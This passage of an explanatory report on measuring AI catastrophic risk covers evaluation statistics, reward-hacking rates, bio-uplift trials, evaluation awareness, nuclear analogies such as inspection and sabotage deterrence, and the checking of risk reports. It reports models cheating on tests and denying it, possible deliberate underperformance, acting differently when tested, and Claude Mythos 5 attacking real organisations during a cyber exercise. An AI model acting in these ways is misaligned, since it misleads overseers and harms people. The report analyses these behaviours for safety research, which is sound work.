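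Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. If it succeeds three times, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%. But one genuine success is enough to show that the system can do the task.

Failures are harder to interpret, and a low score is best read as the least the system can do. A model that fails may have lacked time, tools or good instructions. AISI limited each task in its main comparison to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, but it has allowed up to 100 million in other experiments and expects recent models to do better with more tokens. A model may also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities, as Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

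High scores can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, for example. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Counting cheating runs as successes overstates a model's ability, so someone has to check how it got its answers. AISI does this with manual review and an AI monitor.

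A capability score is mainly relevant to the first step of Carlsmith's six-step argument, which is whether people can build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power. A model that completes a simulated attack has made some progress towards that level of ability, but its score is not evidence that it would attack anyone on its own initiative.

### What a system does unasked

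Cheating is convenient to measure because it is common and the stakes can be low. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety and security flaws, launched a public tracker of its results. One of its tests places AI agents in 25 scenarios where they can get a good score without doing the task, and counts how often they take this shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

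Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 such situations. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%.

These rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a measure made by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. The two models that cheated least were Opus 5.5, at 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%. Any OpenAI model in that ranking must have cheated at least 39% of the time, yet OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking. The model versions may differ, but a buyer or regulator who saw only one ranking would get a very different impression of OpenAI from one who saw only the other. Each percentage describes how a model behaved in one set of situations, not a fixed property of the model.

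TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* explains why Gray Swan cares about small dishonesties. If training rewards a model for passing a check, the model can learn to pass without doing the work, and Gray Swan expects that habit to cause worse trouble when more is at stake. The mechanism is plausible, but a cheating rate on low-stakes tasks can't show that the habit carries over to high-stakes ones, and a model that games a coding test doesn't necessarily seek power over people.

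AISI also found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones. It thinks cheating depends more on how a company trained the model, which suggests that better training can reduce it. The finding also means that researchers can't predict the next model's tendencies by extrapolating from earlier models, as they can to some extent with capabilities.

Rare behaviour is harder to test for. Suppose a model does nothing seriously harmful in 1,000 runs. Dividing 3 by the number of runs, as with the years without nuclear war, gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance of serious harm per run. If people then give the model a million similar tasks a day, that bound allows up to 3,000 seriously harmful acts a day, and a single one might be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

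### How much a system helps people do harm

METR (2026), a group that tests advanced AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This measure of the model's capability alarmed people who study biological weapons, but it did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to get anything done in a laboratory.

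*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Of the 153 participants, all with little laboratory experience, 76 could use the internet but no AI, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one later.

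That outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that AI gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent virologists.

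AI's help to novices appeared much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies measured different things, but their ranges do not overlap.

One explanation is that beginners don't get the best answers out of a model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions. Leading experts scored 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their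 most helpful resource.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often incorrect, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice held the novices back more than their lack of manual skill did, a repeat of the trial today could find a larger effect. But trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and testing a new model properly in a laboratory takes longer than that, while testing it on a computer is quick. One response is to make the quick tests more like real work. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers are tidier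 than what a laboratory produces.

Even a large, clear uplift would not be enough to support a claim about extinction. The trial did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into a whole project. Someone would also have to want to cause a pandemic, and then make a pathogen far more dangerous than the trial's virus and release it successfully.

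### When the system recognises the test

A test is a good guide to how an AI system behaves elsewhere only if the system behaves the same way when tested. Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, could lead it to behave differently in tests. In one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

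If a safe system passes a certain test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 30% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a pass triples the odds that the system is safe. But a dangerous system that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over may also pass 90% of the time. A pass would then leave the odds unchanged, however many times the evaluator repeated the test.

The 96% figure does not show that this happened, because a model may know it is being tested and still behave as usual. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 leaves unclear whether awareness changes the model's behaviour. The company looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36%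 for three earlier models. It gave little indication of whether the choices got better or worse.

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI measured the effect more directly by comparing results from a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use, drawn from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

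This is the opposite of what most people had feared, seemingly because the models often misidentified the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they mistook the warning for a malicious instruction that they should resist. The study covered only six models and its cases were only roughly matched, but it is enough to show that awareness of being tested can bias a result in either direction. The ranking held up better than the rates did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use.

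A model can make the reverse mistake and treat reality as a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. That seems right, since a model that can't reliably tell simulation from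 reality will sometimes mistake real targets for simulated ones.

The main advantage of AI research is that researchers can experiment on the systems, but the incident also shows that these experiments are not always harmless. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

Evaluators have several partial responses to evaluation awareness. Anthropic bases some scenarios on records of real internal work. OpenAI has models continue real conversations from which it has removed identifying details, but small inconsistencies in the simulated parts can still reveal the test. A scenario that fooled one generation of models may not fool the next. OpenAI also watches how its models behave during training and in real use, where there is no artificial test to recognise. However, a rare failure may take a long time to appear, and monitors can miss it. To look for rare failures, OpenAI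 uses AI auditors that keep adjusting a scenario in response to what the model does. Anthropic says it will keep separate lines of argument for safety so that its case doesn't rest on behavioural tests alone.

### Why simple models of AI catastrophe fail

A mathematical model might settle the question if experiments on today's systems can't. Kovarik and colleagues ask what such a model would have to contain to evaluate the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis is an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

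They illustrate their method with a rocket. Alice is sure her rocket will reach the Moon because she has pointed it straight at the Moon. Bob replies that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still is useless for judging Bob's argument, even if it is simple and elegant. A useful model can be inaccurate in many other ways, but it has to include the Moon's movement.

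The argument for extinction has four steps, and each one sets a condition.

| Step in the argument | What a model must therefore contain | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify what they value perfectly | Concepts such as "harm" that are not basic building blocks of the model | A game with two buttons, "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as a resource | An environment in which the AI can alter or dismantle nearly everything | An online conference venue with fixed furniture |
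| People depend on those surroundings, so extreme disruption would kill them | An outcome that stands for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst result is a crash |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI | At least one way round them, such as people who react to the AI, or events its designers did not foresee | A model of Earth inside the computer game Minecraft |

Two more conditions apply whatever the argument. Someone must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate, which rules out using chess to study medieval war. For a rigorous result, excellent mathematicians must also be able to work out the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is at least nearly the best.

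The last of these conditions conflicts with the others, because every feature that makes a model more relevant also makes it harder to analyse. Toy problems and some kinds of poker are simple enough to solve but leave out what the argument is about, while the real world contains everything in the table and nobody can solve it. Researchers could experiment instead, but that might mean building ever more powerful AI and so risking extinction. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction caused by AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

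If this is right, simple models give both sides less reason for confidence. A sceptic can't take comfort from a model in which nothing goes wrong, because it may have no way for things to go wrong. Nor can a worried researcher rely on one in which the AI always escapes control, if the modeller built in that result.

Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge the best reply to their argument, which is that researchers can divide the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model, much as nuclear winter researchers do. Researchers who test AI systems for cheating already study part of the first step, how systems behave when the stated goal differs from the intended one. Others could study whether a given restriction holds against systems of known strength.

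Kovarik and colleagues also require a provable solution, a standard most sciences could not meet. Climate scientists, for example, run a model too complex to solve by hand and compare its results with what happened after a volcanic eruption. Kovarik and colleagues concede that a model nobody can solve may still be useful for experiments, so their argument applies more strongly to rigorous proof than to science in general.

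The weak point in this reply is the word "independent". How well a restriction holds probably depends on how capable the AI is and how strongly it is inclined to get round it, so results from separate studies may not combine neatly. There is also no observed event, like a volcanic eruption, to check the combined answer against. The claim that the danger is invisible is therefore too strong for the separate parts of the problem, though it may still be true of the danger as a whole.

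Even a proof of the hypothesis would not give a probability of extinction, because the hypothesis is about goals pursued with unlimited power. Kovarik and colleagues leave open how much power it would take to cause the catastrophe and whether any real system could gain that much.

### From a test score to an amount of harm

No accepted theory connects test results to harm, so most attempts to link the two in 2025 and 2026, including the cyberattack model described earlier, have relied on people's judgement. For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters what a laboratory trial would imply about risk outside the laboratory. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the novice trial found that AI made people five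 times as successful.

Such a forecast might assume that a quarter of the risk comes from novices like those in the trial, that this part rises in proportion to their success rate, and that the rest stays the same. A fivefold uplift would then double the total risk (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). On the same assumptions, the 1.4-fold uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated would raise the risk by about 10%, and the top of their range, 2.6, would raise it by 40%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for instance by taking a fivefold uplift as a sign that AI was also helping trained biologists.

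There are two reasons to be cautious about the doubling. First, experts and superforecasters had expected 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group to complete the core tasks, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. People who misjudged the trial by that much may also misjudge what it implies about outbreaks. Second, their forecasts moved closer together after they saw the trial's results, but they had also seen each other's answers. As in a Delphi study, the agreement doesn't show that the forecasts improved. Estimating the risk of extinction would also require an estimate of how likely an outbreak is to cause it.

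Companies face the same gap when they decide which test scores are too high. In aviation and nuclear power, a firm sets the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and works backwards to the measurements that would indicate a greater risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied this standard to the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. They looked for policies that state how strong a model's safeguards must be once it reaches a certain test score, and that use a risk model to explain why that strength is enough. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field, but a company that has never set an acceptable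 level of risk can't show that a given test score keeps it within that level.

The problem has outlasted those policies. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but objected that Anthropic had stated no score that would have changed its conclusion. Without such a score, the decision depends on the judgement of whoever reads the results.

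For loss of control, researchers lack even a rough way to link test results to risk. Forecasters who connect laboratory uplift with disease can at least draw on records of past outbreaks and accidents. Researchers have no comparable record for judging whether a fall in cheating from 4% to 1% makes an AI takeover four times less likely, slightly less likely or no less likely.

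## Using nuclear history as evidence about AI

Because no AI takeover has happened, many researchers study the history of nuclear weapons instead. They have borrowed techniques from it, such as fault trees, but they also treat the history itself as evidence of what to expect from AI. Such arguments need rules, because two people can easily draw opposite lessons from the Cold War.

### What the comparison is used for

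Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear case. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched the web and databases of articles and preprints for terms such as "arms control" together with "artificial intelligence", then checked the reference lists of the works selected. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations about AI. Excluding works without recommendations may bias the sample toward those that find the analogy useful, since a historian who concluded that the Cold War has no bearing on AI would have had little to recommend.

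The works fall into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear history used | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | From the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control | Spies got secrets out of the wartime bomb project, so developers should not leave AI safety work for a last, secret stretch |
| International security and strategy | The arms race and deterrence | A race is especially dangerous when the rivals are closely matched |
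| International institutions and agreements | Inspections and arms-control treaties | Governments could control advanced chips as they control uranium |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that a risk is below a set limit |

Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even though the technologies differ greatly. Researchers can borrow existing terms for discussing deterrence and stability, and they can learn from nuclear policies that failed. Bold proposals also become easier to discuss when they have a respectable precedent. For example, a plan to put dangerous AI work under international control would have one in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work.

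These uses are legitimate, but only the warnings are evidence about what would happen with AI, and they require nuclear weapons and AI to be more similar than Hatz allows. In one of the reviewed works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. This is a warning about AI only if China would see an American plan for AI the same way. Even to conclude that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, one has to know why it succeeded for nuclear weapons.

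### A test for an analogy

A researcher can test an analogy in four steps, shown here with the lesson about secrecy.

1. **State the feature carried over.** "AI is like the bomb" is too vague to check. "Rivals soon obtain the secrets of a leading project" is specific enough.
2. **Show that it caused the outcome in the nuclear case.** Soviet spies did obtain American designs, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely followed one of them. Soviet physicists might have managed without the designs, but probably later.
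3. **Check that it holds for AI.** A trained AI model is a file, so a thief who gets into the right computer can take a working copy.
4. **Look for a rival comparison that points the other way.** In aviation, China has struggled for decades to match Western jet engines, despite plenty of spying, because much of the skill lies in manufacturing. Running a stolen model takes chips but no such skill, so the bomb seems the better guide here.

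The second step is usually the hardest, because history ran only once.

### Inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's declaration of its nuclear material is correct (the material is where the country says it is) and complete (there is no more of it elsewhere). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on both checks for rules on large-scale AI development.

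The feature carried over is that a dangerous project needs a scarce physical input that inspectors can count. The IAEA treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power:

total computation = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

An inspector who has counted a site's chips can work out the largest model that the site could train in a given time. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. With 10,000 chips, the same job would take nearly three years.

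Several differences between nuclear material and AI would make an inspector's job harder. An instrument can distinguish uranium for power stations, usually enriched to less than 5%, from uranium for bombs, enriched to about 90%, but the same chip can serve a chatbot or train a dangerous model. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, while programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, an inspector who could ignore sites with fewer than 100,000 chips today would, five years from now, have to find sites with about 3,000. Someone can also copy a trained model without leaving a gap in anyone's inventory.

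Inspection could still work for declared sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. If 1% of racks have been tampered with, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also considers placing inspectors permanently at data centres and chip factories, and cites the START I treaty, which allowed continuous monitoring of some missile facilities.

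Random checks of declared sites cannot show whether a country has undeclared ones. Iraq passed its IAEA inspections in the 1980s while running a secret bomb programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. For AI, the best substitute for such checks may be satellite monitoring, which the superpowers relied on in the early 1970s, when the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its soil. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat.

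It is less clear that inspection caused countries to comply. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over 50 years, but only two major ones in other areas of arms control. But governments tend to sign treaties they think they can verify and already intend to keep, so the success of those treaties overstates what inspectors could achieve against an unwilling country. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes the success of the chemical weapons treaty partly to challenge inspections, which a member can demand at short notice, though no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, but this is hard to show.

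Biological weapons are the obvious alternative comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, partly because the equipment for making a weapon also makes vaccines, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. A trained model resembles a microbe more than a warhead because it is easy to copy and has many peaceful uses. The nuclear comparison is therefore reasonable for controlling the training of the largest models but poor for controlling the models afterwards. This narrower claim fits Baker's view that verification could be manageable if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

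### Deterrence by sabotage

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without expecting a devastating reply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a counterpart called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert action or cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Each state expects this response, so it refrains from making such a bid.

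*Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The paper comes from MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of superintelligence. The table compares the paper's view of MAIM with the nuclear case.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | AI project, in MIRI's view |
|---|---|---|
| The state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line | The attack is the line | Ordinary progress may bring a model most of the way |
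| Rivals can see the line being crossed | Satellites and radar detect launches | Rivals would have to judge a project's abilities from a distance |
| The line is clear | Yes | AI takes over research gradually |
| The threat is feasible | Submarines would survive to strike back | Sabotage would probably only delay the project |
| The threat is believable | Disputed, since a reply could be suicidal | Open attacks risk a wider war |
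| The cost outweighs the gain | The attacker's country is destroyed | The state loses time, but might have gained world dominance |
| The other side weighs costs and benefits | Assumed | Assumed, though fear may lead to gambling |

A calculation shows why the sixth condition matters. Suppose a state would gain 100 units if its project succeeded and lose only the project's cost, 1 unit, if a rival sabotaged it. The project is worth attempting unless sabotage succeeds more than 99% of the time. If the state would instead lose 100 units, a 50% success rate would be enough to deter it. If MAD worked, it did so by making the potential loss enormous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. A cautious government might still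 hold back from an expensive project that would probably fail.

Rivals might also misjudge how far a project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had made up for a lack of computing power. A state that watches only chips could miss a breakthrough. It could also mistake a new cloud-computing service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it.

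Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the parallel with MAD was only "pedagogical". They argue that critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judged MAIM by the standards of retaliation, although it relies on striking first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that vague red lines can deter, that rivals would have months or years to react under most projections, and that slowing a dangerous project is useful even without stopping it.

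This is a fair answer to the objection that MAIM is unlike MAD, but it also means that the long nuclear peace provides no evidence for MAIM. Iran is a less comforting precedent. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Cuban missile crisis suggests that luck may have helped prevent nuclear war under MAD.

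Other strategists draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals feel threatened. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also starts from what stabilised the Cold War, but it recommends making the AI industry more resilient. During the Cold War, states protected their weapons while their cities remained exposed. The choice between the two AI policies therefore depends on whether a data centre is more like a missile submarine or a city, which nuclear history cannot settle.

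Mathematical models have this problem too. In the simplest version of the model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has reason to sabotage the other. This result follows from the payoffs the modeller chose, and the model provides no way to test them.

### War games and role-playing exercises

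Nuclear strategists have used games since at least the 1960s to study decisions that nobody has had to make. Players take the roles of leaders and choose how to respond to a crisis, and rules or a referee determine the results. AI researchers now use similar games.

A game is most informative when researchers run it many times and change one thing. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams handle crises between two nuclear powers. They varied only whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was open to hacking. Vulnerability created no immediate pressure to strike first, although many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to panic and do so. Some of these teams did, however, give lower commanders or machines the authority to launch. Teams that could hack the enemy became overconfident and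 took more aggressive action against its nuclear forces. The effective sample size is 115, because the players on each team decided together.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) compared an online game with a survey. Two of the game's three fictional countries had nuclear weapons, and in 216 of the 425 games they also had special types such as low-yield bombs. In the survey, having these special types appeared to make escalation more likely, but the effect was smaller in the game. Using either method alone would have made the answer seem more certain than it was.

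Other games mainly reveal what players had not thought of. RAND ran one four times, using a scenario in which officials advise the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Four runs are enough to show that a government would need to identify the attacker quickly, but not to estimate how often it would get this wrong.

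The share of wargames in which players use nuclear weapons can't be read directly as the probability that leaders would use them in a real crisis. Suppose players use nuclear weapons in 30 of 100 games. If such a crisis happens once in 50 years and leaders behave like the players, the risk is 0.6% a year. If real leaders are a tenth as likely to use them, it is 0.06%. Nobody knows how much to adjust for the fact that players risk nothing and the designers chose a crisis serious enough to be interesting.

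The designers' beliefs can also affect a game's results. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 sessions. In most of them, companies moved faster than governments could regulate. The designers had built the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early, so it is not really a finding. Three people who had helped to design the game also ran the sessions, decided matters such as how safe an advanced system was, and then drew the lessons. The paper acknowledges this, and also that only 17 sessions have written records.

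Players' choices are better evidence than the referee's rulings. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in games, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop whoever was ahead. This shows that informed people can find MAIM's logic persuasive under pressure. MIRI mentions games in which the United States and China kept sabotaging each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. That result depends on how effective the referee let sabotage be.

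### How much the differences matter

Critics say nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. A nuclear weapon has one purpose and governments controlled it from the start, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop and sell. AI is also software, which people can copy and change quickly. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon does, but people still disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all.

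These differences weaken some analogies more than others. Copying makes trained models much harder to count, but it hardly affects a count of the chips in a data centre. Private ownership makes inspection harder because companies have trade secrets to protect, but it has less bearing on how a president would react to an ambiguous attack. Critics of an analogy should therefore say which step of the argument fails, and supporters should say which feature of the nuclear case carries over to AI.

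Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, accepts that AI lacks state control and reliable means of verification, but thinks this gives nuclear experts more reason to get involved. Their experience of bargaining between rivals may well help, which is a reason to include them but doesn't show that nuclear policies would work for AI.

A better defence is that a partial analogy can suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test on AI. For example, nuclear history suggests that remote monitoring with occasional visits can catch cheating at declared sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes trial inspections of data centres. Two friendly governments could hold such a trial now, with one team hiding a forbidden training run and the other trying to find it.

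## Getting the work checked: peer review, secrecy and official panels

After a trial inspection, the team that hid the training run can reveal where it was, which shows whether the inspectors were right. Estimates of existential risk can't be tested this way, so readers rely on other people to check the data and the reasoning. How much checking a result gets depends on where it appears and who can see the evidence.

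### Journals, preprints, forums and company reports

In peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, usually anonymous and unpaid, who advise whether to publish it. A preprint is a manuscript that researchers post online before peer review. Much of the work on AI risk appears only as a preprint or forum post. AI companies also publish their own risk reports. The table gives rough tendencies, all of which have exceptions.

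| Route | Who checks before release | What the checking tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | A few outside specialists | Poor methods, ignored earlier work, overstated conclusions | Errors in data or code that nobody opens |
| Preprint | Almost nobody | Errors in papers that attract attention later | Errors in papers that few people read |
| Forum | Nobody, unless the writer asks | Unclear definitions and weak steps, often within hours | Assumptions that most of the forum's readers share |
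| Company report | Company staff, sometimes an outside reviewer | Factual mistakes about the company's own systems | Convenient choices of test, and evidence left out |

Journals are slow to publish research. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, and its organisers released a report in July 2023. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), came out almost two years after the report. By then, Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised the use of such forecasts in policy. A two-year delay matters little for a study of how soot blocks sunlight, but AI systems may be obsolete by the time a study of them appears.

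Journals give critics a formal place to reply, and Robock and Toon used it to challenge the Los Alamos study of nuclear winter. But editing and review don't guarantee correct numbers. For example, the apparent slip in Hellman's 2021 chapter was published in an edited study.

Forum readers respond much faster. In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, published a note on how much AI was helping researchers at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's useful output. Kwa warned that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

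Kwa got two useful responses when the note appeared on LessWrong. One reader suggested that making code easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Another spelled out an assumption the note had left unclear. If half of a researcher's time goes on other work, and that work has to keep pace with the code, even instant coding can only double output. Claude can check algebra well, but these comments were about whether the model fitted real research.

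Some reports get a more formal review without a journal. Open Philanthropy published comments from named reviewers on Carlsmith's 2021 report, along with the probabilities those reviewers gave for the steps in his argument. Their overall probabilities ranged from well under 1% to more than 70%. A journal would normally have used the reviews privately to decide whether to accept the report, and readers would not have seen how much the reviewers disagreed.

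Company reports contain evidence that nobody else has, but the company decides what goes in. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Six months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

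Anthropic's next report, in August, had a similar weakness. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes several objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not, though METR did review two sections.

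### Agreeing in advance what would change your mind

Referees and forum readers usually comment on finished work. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what evidence would change their minds. This makes it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome result.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this in April and May 2023, after its tournament had changed few minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven participants were specialists worried about AI. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two specialists, were sceptical. For eight weeks they read, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most of the cruxes would have an answer by 2030. The median sceptic spent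 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
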